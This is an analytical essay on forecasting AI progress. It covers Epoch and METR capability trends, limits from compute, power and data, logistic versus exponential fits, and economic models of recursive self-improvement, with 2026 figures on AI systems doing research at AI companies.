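Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. Its statistical model estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each test by finding the values that best fit the results. When the best systems reach full marks on one test, Epoch can add a harder one and use the results of systems that took both to place the tests on the same scale. On this index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has recently grown by about 14 points a year.

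A steady rise in points on Epoch's index is consistent with exponential growth in time horizons, just as a steady rise in Elo ratings is consistent with exponential growth in the odds of winning. The writer Ramez Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the systems METR has tested, about five points on the index go with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year is then 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. This is close to the four-month figure but only weakly confirms it, because the conversion comes from METR's own measurements.

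Epoch AI also checked whether progress had sped up, and found that it had on three of the measures it examined. These measures focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of tasks may not have sped up as much.

### Years to the limits at constant rates

Genewein and colleagues estimate growth in effective compute from three factors. Better hardware has increased computation per dollar about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. In 2012, for example, the program AlexNet set a record at recognising objects in photographs. After ten years of threefold gains, developers could match it with about one 59,000th of the computation.

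These factors multiply to 11.25-fold growth a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold. They call this conservative because the gain from algorithms alone is sixfold a year in one estimate for recent AI models.

Each factor corresponds to one of the sources of growth in Forethought's estimate, so we can calculate how long each would last at a constant rate:

years = orders of magnitude left / log₁₀(growth per year).

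| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left | Growth per year | Years to the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better software | 12 | 3-fold | 25 |
| Better chips | 6 | 1.5-fold | 34 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 5 | 2.5-fold | 13 |

Growth would slow in steps. Effective compute would rise about 11-fold a year for 13 years, until chip production reached its limit. It would then rise 4.5-fold a year for the next 12 years, until software reached its limit. After that, it would rise 1.5-fold a year for another nine years as chips continued to improve. More than half of the 23 orders of magnitude would come in the first 13 years.

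The software estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Forethought's range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude gives 19 to 31 years, but if algorithms improve sixfold a year, 12 orders of magnitude would take only 15 years. For chips, the 200-fold improvement that Epoch expects from present technology would run out after 13 years, and the remaining 21 years would depend on a new kind of chip. Production could keep growing at the same rate for 35 years if it could use all the sun's energy, but people would have to surround the sun with solar panels by the end of that period.

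### Exponential or logistic growth

Most growth that starts out exponential eventually levels off. A logistic curve describes the simplest way this can happen. If A is capability, K is the limit and k is the growth rate at the start, then

growth rate = k × (1 − A/K).

When A is tiny compared with K, the second factor is almost 1 and growth looks exponential. The table below shows how the slowdown would look to someone tracking a quantity that at first doubles every four months.

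| Share of the limit | Growth rate compared with the start | Time since reaching 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 14 months earlier |
| 10% | 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 13 months |
| 90% | 10% | 25 months |
| 99% | 1% | 39 months |

When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its limit, its proportional growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, far too little to notice in data as noisy as METR's. The rate falls to half its original value at the midpoint, which is then log₂ 9, or about 3.2, original doubling times away. A trend could therefore show no visible slowdown and be just over a year from that point.

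METR replies that a logistic curve fits its data poorly because the data show no sign of growth slowing. It adds that when only the left side of the curve is visible, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the limit. The second point is right, but it also means that the data can't show that the limit is far away.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They put the curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. The logistic curve's root-mean-square error was about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

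The comparison favours the logistic curve. Ge and colleagues fitted that curve by minimising errors in minutes, so the recent systems, with horizons of an hour or more, largely determined its shape. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a factor-of-two error counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and they describe plateauing as a plausible alternative rather than an established result.

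Later measurements ruled out the simple version of Ge and colleagues' curve. A logistic curve reaches half its limit at its midpoint, which here was June 2025. The best systems then had horizons of about 100 minutes on the data in the paper, so the implied limit was a little over three hours. The paper appeared on 9 February 2026, and later that month METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Even the bottom of the estimate's very wide confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the implied limit.

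Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats capability as the product of two logistic curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches models to work through a problem step by step before they answer. In their fit, the basic model's curve passed its midpoint in November 2024, but reasoning was then starting to improve quickly and kept total capability growing. They also prove that a product of several such curves, with evenly spaced midpoints, keeps growing fast until the last one flattens. Growth that looks like a single exponential may therefore come from a series of separate technologies, each of which eventually stops improving.

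In this model, the midpoint for reasoning was June 2026. The model began to diverge from METR's trend only that July, when METR's old tasks had become too easy to test it. METR's November update showed continued exponential growth, which is evidence against an abrupt stop but doesn't show how long the growth will last. In the model, that depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning arrives in time, which no curve fitted to past data can predict.

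Growth must eventually become logistic, but this is a practical objection to extrapolating AI trends only if there is a separate reason to think the limit is near. Ord notes that the early part of a logistic curve follows an exponential very closely. If AI is now at a millionth of its limit, growth has slowed by one part in a million, and it will have slowed by only 1% after another ten-thousandfold rise.

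### Shortages of money, power and data

Shortages could be such a reason. Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long, because world output is limited. If spending on AI hardware were 1% of world output today, it would reach 100% in about five years at that rate. By then the number of chips would have grown by two of the five orders of magnitude that energy on Earth allows. If spending then grew only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, and chips didn't become cheaper to make, the remaining three orders of magnitude would take more than 230 years. The table's figure of 13 years for chip production therefore depends on AI making the economy grow far faster than it ever has.

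Electricity gives a similar result. If AI chips now use 0.2% of the world's supply, the middle of Forethought's range, and their number grows 2.5-fold a year with no change in power per chip, they would need the entire present supply in about seven years. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, some 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip manufacturing as the tightest constraints. Power is thus unlikely to end the trend this decade, but it could well do so in the next.

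Data could run out sooner. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that developers would use up all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this relatively smoothly by having AI systems learn from their own attempts at tasks, in simulation and in the real world. This already works in programming and mathematics, but it is much harder where nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded, such as in choosing a research direction.

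In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the economist Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimate how slower growth in computation would affect METR's trend. Computation and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and they assume that algorithms improve only as fast as researchers get more computation for their experiments. Together, these imply that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computation. If computation went from growing fourfold a year to twofold, a four-month doubling time would become eight months. Using OpenAI's projection of its own future computation, they find that AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

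The dispute is over whether algorithms can keep improving without more computation. If they can keep improving threefold a year, progress will continue long after spending levels off. Genewein and colleagues calculate that improvements in hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a given AI system at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs a billion dollars in computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This would make existing AI abilities much cheaper to use, but wouldn't guarantee new ones.

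Recent evidence from Anthropic leaves the question open. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics point out that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing even faster, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose writer works at OpenAI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which attributes much of the acceleration to spending and other inputs but can't determine how much came from AI doing research. Outsiders can't easily check either view because the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

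### Whether the trends measure general ability

Even if a trend continues, it may not show what people think it shows. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would show only perfect reliability on one kind of task. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own account that the tasks never involve working or competing with others, rarely penalize mistakes, and in only a few cases require using a scarce resource sparingly. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

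METR accepts much of this. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee could do in two hours, since someone who already knows the project would be faster. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success falls substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. In the November update, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

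Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work, which are a more direct check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without help.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Naam still concludes from the company's data that real progress is much slower than METR's chart suggests. At 80% reliability, he finds a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty instructions and tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times as high.

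Both descriptions can be true. If we treat the tasks in the table as three and six hours long and fit METR's formula to them, the 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to 141 in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 17, a doubling time of about a year and a half. Success now falls more gradually as tasks get longer, so the agents have improved a lot on long tasks but have become only slightly more reliable on short ones. This calculation is rough because it uses only two points for each month, and the 80% figures lie outside the range of the data. The tasks may also have become harder as researchers gave the agents more ambitious work.

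A fixed gap between tests and real work would only delay the trend. Even a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if the time horizon doubles every four months. A widening gap is a more serious problem, because it means that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly. The success rate at which the horizon should be measured depends on how much trouble a failure causes. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if somebody can quickly check its work and discard the failures, but not if each failure takes a day to find.

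METR has also compared AI with people by cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI produce the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had already made 82 improvements, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain cost them about $2,500. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best one gained about 1.5%, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. With larger budgets, people produced more improvement for the money. The AI agents could find cheap improvements but ran out of good ideas sooner than people did, which a time horizon alone would not show.

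Even within software, equal steps on METR's chart aren't equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They estimated how difficult each task is for AI based on which systems solved it, then compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold.

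Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. When they replaced the horizon with a direct estimate of each system's ability, the chart looked almost the same. But they see no reason why the relationship between task length and difficulty should stay roughly linear beyond METR's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again between week-long and month-long tasks, horizons could shoot up with little real progress. If it rises steeply, horizons could stall while AI continued to improve.

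Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do. Without equal units, he thinks we can't tell whether AI is improving exponentially or has stalled. This is right about "capability" in the abstract, but many forecasts don't need such units. For example, we can check a forecast that AI will write a working compiler by a certain date without measuring capability on any scale.

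### Extrapolations that failed

Processor clock speed is a clear example of a trend that stopped. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 million cycles a second in 1978, and the Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion by 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years. Extending that trend to 2024 gives about 600 billion cycles a second, a hundred times the roughly 6 billion that the fastest desktop processors reached that year. The trend stopped because shrinking transistors no longer reduced their power use in proportion to their size, so faster chips would have overheated.

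But computers kept improving after clock speeds stalled. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, and they used them to build processors that do many calculations at once, which is the kind of work AI training depends on. Computation per dollar continued to rise, much as in the model where one technology takes over from another. A forecast of total computation would have done well, even though a forecast of the speed of a single calculation would have been badly wrong.

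Other extrapolations have been far too low. In 2012, Hanson asked AI researchers how far their fields had come towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years, and extended their answers in a straight line. An answer of 10%, for example, implies that the whole distance takes 200 years. He concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away, as Ege Erdil (2025) recounts in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. The straight line failed badly in individual fields, and AI has since roughly matched skilled human forecasters and produced new mathematics. If progress had instead doubled every seven years, 10% would have become 100% in 23 years. Hanson's forecast could still technically come true, since it concerns AI that matches people at everything.

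Erdil gives other examples of people expecting future AI to resemble the AI of their time. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for every situation. Systems that learn from examples soon proved this wrong. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that included none of the abilities that seemed most important nine years later, such as programming, mathematics and generating images.

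Forecasters can also be too cautious when they extend an exponential. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her forecast above that in case growth had sped up. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, because the horizon had already gone from about 5 hours to 12. The measurement was very noisy, but in May METR added a model at the edge of what its tasks could measure. Her main mistake was to give too much weight to the earlier years, when growth was slower.

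Erdil concludes that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. For those tasks, he prefers to reason from the brain, which shows that 30 years of one brain's computation and experience are enough for any cognitive task a person can do. Once developers have that much computation and data, they only lack a good enough algorithm. This approach helps forecast when AI will reach human level, but it can't be extended beyond that level in the same way, because no brain exists to show how much computation a more capable mind would need.

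## How long self-improvement could last

Constant growth rates are a natural assumption while people do most of the research. In 1965, I. J. Good argued that the rate would not stay constant once machines took over the research. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, whether or not it leads to an explosion.

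"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the argument gives a reason to expect each machine to improve on the last but doesn't show how large the improvements would be or how soon they would come. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, even infinitely many would add up to only twice the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn against assuming that progress must keep accelerating once AI has fully automated AI research. The acceleration could stop if new ideas become harder to find, or if something other than researchers is in short supply.

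### The growth equation

A common model of self-improvement is

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, k sets the initial pace and r is the returns exponent. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed at which it rises, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps climbing and A reaches infinity on a definite date.

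Starting from A = 1, the time needed to reach a level A is

t = (A^(1−r) − 1) / (k(1 − r)),

or ln(A)/k when r is exactly 1. With k = 1 per year, this gives:

| Returns exponent | Years to a tenfold rise | Years to a millionfold rise | Years to a trillionfold rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 74 | 1,250 |

A small change in r changes the trillionfold rise enormously but the tenfold rise hardly at all. Someone who watched A grow tenfold, with measurements as noisy as those of AI capability, would therefore struggle to tell which row applied. Ord also concludes that near the borderline, nobody can measure progress precisely enough to predict what will happen next.

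The exponent can be derived from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time can hinder one another and duplicate results. The exponent β is above zero, because the easiest ideas are found first. With a fixed number of researchers, technology would therefore grow more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to the growing number of people available to do research.

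AI changes this because the researchers can be programs. If A is the efficiency of those programs and C is the computing power they run on, then the amount of research labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C is fixed, this is the growth equation again, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, which makes research 2^0.6 (1.52) times as fast. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^0.4 (1.32). The growth rate therefore rises by 15% with each doubling, and r is 1.2. If we swap the two values, the growth rate falls by 13% with each doubling, and r is 0.8.

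Ord points out that this version of the model covers only gains in efficiency. The amount of AI labour explodes, but each researcher is no more intelligent than before. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Why cycle time matters

Nearly everyone who uses these equations expects some limit to stop capability from becoming infinite, and uses them only for the period before that. But Ord found in August 2026 that the infinite result depends on assuming that improvement feeds back continuously, and that this assumption is wrong from the start.

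In practice, AI improves in cycles. A person or an AI has an idea, tests it, trains a new system and uses that system to work on the next idea. Ord compares this to audio feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Ord calls the length of one full cycle the generation time, and in AI research it can be months or years.

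After any finite number of cycles, each with a finite gain, capability is still finite. It can reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before then, which requires the length of each cycle to shrink towards zero quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose that AI does the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the cycles took 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, their total length would grow without bound, so capability would not reach infinity by any date.

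If each cycle of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, but the minimum may change little else. For example, if every cycle doubled capability, the first took a year, and each later cycle was 10% shorter than the one before until it reached the minimum, capability would rise about a trillionfold in forty cycles.

| Shortest possible cycle | Time to a trillionfold rise |
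| --- | --- |
| No minimum | 9.9 years |
| 1 month | 10.5 years |
| 3 months | 14 years |
| 12 months | 40 years |

If cycles had no minimum length, capability would become infinite after exactly ten years. A one-month minimum prevents that but delays the trillionfold rise by only about eight months. The danger or promise of very fast growth therefore depends much more on whether cycles can become short than on whether the curve has a true singularity.

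Ord notes that some loops take far longer than others. Replacing the most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, and finding a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system, so he expects the gains to run out quickly. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider whether the months needed to train a system from scratch could be an obstacle, and conclude that developers might find ways round it. Ord accepts that training time could shrink, but only to some minimum.

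*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar delay in its equations. The delay lasts until an improvement has made research more productive, so it covers testing and deployment as well as training.

Ord thinks a path with four phases is plausible:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. Cycles become shorter, so the growth rate rises.
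3. Cycles reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a limit and levels off.

On this path, how long the fast growth lasts depends on how much room for improvement is left. If capability doubled every month in the third phase and 12 orders of magnitude remained, the limit would be about 40 months away. Each further order of magnitude would add less than four months.

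The growth rate could rise in the second phase, but that would be weak evidence about what comes later. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Even if that pattern continued forever, the measure would not become infinite on any date.

### Simulating a software-driven acceleration

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated progress after AI has taken over all the research at an AI company. They held the number of chips fixed, so that all progress came from better software, and ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges they considered plausible.

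| Input | Range | Middle of the range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed-up of software progress when AI takes over | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of research effort | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room left for better software, in orders of magnitude | 6 to 16 | About 10 |

The second input equals λ/β in Jones's equation, so it is above 1 exactly when r is. In the model, further improvements become harder to find as software nears its limit.

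In about 60% of cases, AI made more progress within one year than the field as a whole would make in three years at its recent pace. In about 20%, it made more than ten years' worth.

The 60% figure depends heavily on the guess about the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power. If software suddenly improves eight times as fast, it alone produces four years' worth of progress in one year, measured at the recent combined pace. That is more than three years' worth, even if AI never speeds up research further. The feedback loop matters more for the ten-year result, because software would have to average 20 times its recent pace.

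The estimate of how much room for improvement is left is even less certain. One author said in a comment that it came mainly from asking people how far efficiency could rise above the brain's, then having others review the answers. He called it "especially speculative" and accepted that a wider range would be fair, which would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

We can estimate how long such a process might last by combining the middle speed-up with the growth equation. Software efficiency has recently risen about threefold a year. For the last three columns, we assume that growth starts at eight times that rate and that computing power stays fixed, and we ignore both the minimum cycle time and any slowdown near the limit.

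| Improvement in software | At the recent rate | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thousandfold | 6.3 years | 1.7 years | 9 months | 5 months |
| Millionfold | 13 years | 8.4 years | 1.6 years | 6 months |
| Trillionfold | 25 years | 142 years | 3.1 years | 7 months |

When r is 0.8, self-improvement can't sustain itself. After about four years, software would be improving no faster than it does now, and progress would keep slowing. But by then software would be about 33,000 times as efficient, so the same chips could run about 33,000 times as many AI researchers.

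The column for r = 1.2 is the least believable. A trillionfold improvement in seven months requires a doubling about every five days on average, with many of the doublings in the last few weeks. Unless developers could train and test new systems in hours, the minimum time needed for each cycle would extend the seven months to years.

### Whether ideas become too hard to find

The best-known evidence against runaway progress is that research has become much harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity had fallen in farming and medicine.

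The 18-fold increase in researchers came with large gains, even though it suggests severely diminishing returns. Over the roughly four decades in the study, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, so output doubled almost five times for each doubling of effort. If the researchers had been programs whose numbers grew in proportion to the power of the chips they ran on, there would soon have been far more than 18 times as many of them, and progress would have sped up. This calculation overstates the researchers' contribution, because they also had ever better tools and more expensive factories. But it shows that ideas can become much harder to find without stopping a feedback loop.

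Returns to research look much lower in the economy as a whole. For the United States, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a β of about 3 if λ is 1, so each doubling of research effort produces only a third of a doubling in productivity. A self-improvement loop with returns this low would fade quickly.

AI research seems to lie between the two. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the same ratio from growth rates. The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so has the research effort behind it, including staff and computing power for experiments. The ratio is therefore about 1, which is the borderline in the simple model where research labour rises in proportion to efficiency. But other estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would put the ratio between 0.4 and 2.1 if research effort tripled each year.

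In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and that its supporters have not provided any. He cites the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, physical limits, and fields such as chess, where exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement.

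The chess example is weaker than it looks, because linear growth in Elo ratings means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger, since a few years of fast progress can't establish that growth will keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues also call such sustained growth a strong assumption. They expect obstacles to make growth follow an S-curve well before it approaches infinity, but say nobody knows when those obstacles will take effect.

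They also give a reason why the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not slow AI as it has slowed people. Better AI lets developers run more AI researchers as well as cleverer ones. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, in ten years developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today. The chip industry took about four decades to increase its number of researchers 18-fold. With tenfold annual growth, AI developers could do the same in 15 months. Even if spending on chips stopped growing, they could do it in just over two years on Genewein and colleagues' more cautious estimate that costs fall fourfold a year.

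But adding researchers doesn't speed up research proportionally. If λ is 0.6, having ten billion times as many researchers would still make research a million times faster, provided they had everything else they needed.

### Computing power and the wider economy

AI researchers need computing power for their experiments, and copying a researcher doesn't provide more of it. Whether this limits progress depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, adding researchers can keep making up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress no matter how many researchers are added.

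The table below shows how much faster research would go with more AI researchers but the same computing power, if the two inputs start out equally important.

| Increase in researchers | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of their model it was 2.58, which would let researchers make up for scarce computing power. In another, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, it was about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

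Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around expensive experiments. A better researcher might run smaller tests, stop failing ones earlier or learn more from each. These methods would help less if the best algorithms work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that past algorithmic gains have been larger in bigger training runs. In the extreme case, an improved algorithm would add nothing until developers had enough computing power to use it, so self-improvement would stall until somebody built more chips.

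Magnus Vinding extends the objection from AI laboratories to the whole economy. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he argues that a million times as many agents writing software would soon run into shortages of hardware and energy. Overcoming these shortages requires improving mines, factories and power stations, so an intelligence explosion would depend on explosive growth across the economy.

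Vinding borrows a 2010 example from Naam. Intel used its own chips to design the next generation, and faster chips made the design software more powerful. As a group of people and machines, the company was far more capable than any individual and was improving itself, but its growth slowed as it became larger. Vinding adds that cognitive work by computers has grown exponentially for decades, while economic growth has, if anything, declined a little.

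Intel's history is good evidence that a feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee acceleration. It is weaker evidence about the effects of full automation, because Intel's faster chips helped its engineers but could not replace them. Intel still had to hire and train people, so the strength of its loop depended on how much of the work they still had to do. Computers have had the same limited role in the wider economy.

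Vinding's point about hardware and energy still holds despite this reply, but these shortages need not come immediately. Software on existing chips may still improve by many orders of magnitude. A company with better AI can also earn more and buy a larger share of the world's chips, so its progress can speed up before the economy does. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model, along with one in which wider use of AI produces more training data. Both loops are slower than software research because customers take time to adopt AI and chip factories take years to build.

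### What companies measured in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model, Claude, performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind the index, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from no AI involvement to work that AI does without any person. Anthropic placed its work on the scale by examining Slack messages and other internal records. Claude was leading 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration between people and Claude, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

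Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how much each agent achieves. The index also has problems, because there is no standard method for such measurements and companies risk using AI to judge work that AI produced, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

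The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to the speed of research. If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work it leads and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, Claude would have to do 90% of the work instantly. Claude could also speed up the remaining work by helping with it, but new delays can appear. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can no longer review code as fast as Claude produces it, so review has become the constraint.

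Cunningham and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen inside the AI systems themselves. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast.

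Anthropic's direct evidence on pace is less dramatic than its index. The company found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September. METR later estimated a rough doubling on well-specified tasks, but this may partly reflect Anthropic's rising spending on computation. Naam's low estimate of the tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete reliably is consistent with AI speeding researchers up but not yet being able to replace them.

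Other evidence suggests a stronger loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that its researchers find the agents much more useful than before, although the figure doesn't measure what the company gains from them.

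Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the whole loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more people, chips or money. They measure capability on Epoch's index, where tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points. For the acceleration to last, those seven points have to make research productive enough to triple efficiency again at least as quickly. That requires each point to increase research effort by about 15%.

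They then compared this threshold with the productivity gains from AI so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold.

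Even 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate and covers tasks that people do, but research also depends on computing power. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4% per point.

But the return may have risen recently, which the average would not show. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but the return on the last four would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

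A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9% per point, every 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. AI would then more than double the eventual effect of what people and new chips contribute, but progress would still slow if those contributions stopped growing.

Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because its trends show no flattening, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This is weak evidence, because a logistic curve shows almost no flattening until it is close to its midpoint. A September paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others tentatively extrapolates from current trends that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That would remove one bottleneck, the supply of skilled researchers,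 but it would still be unclear how much each new generation of AI would improve the next.

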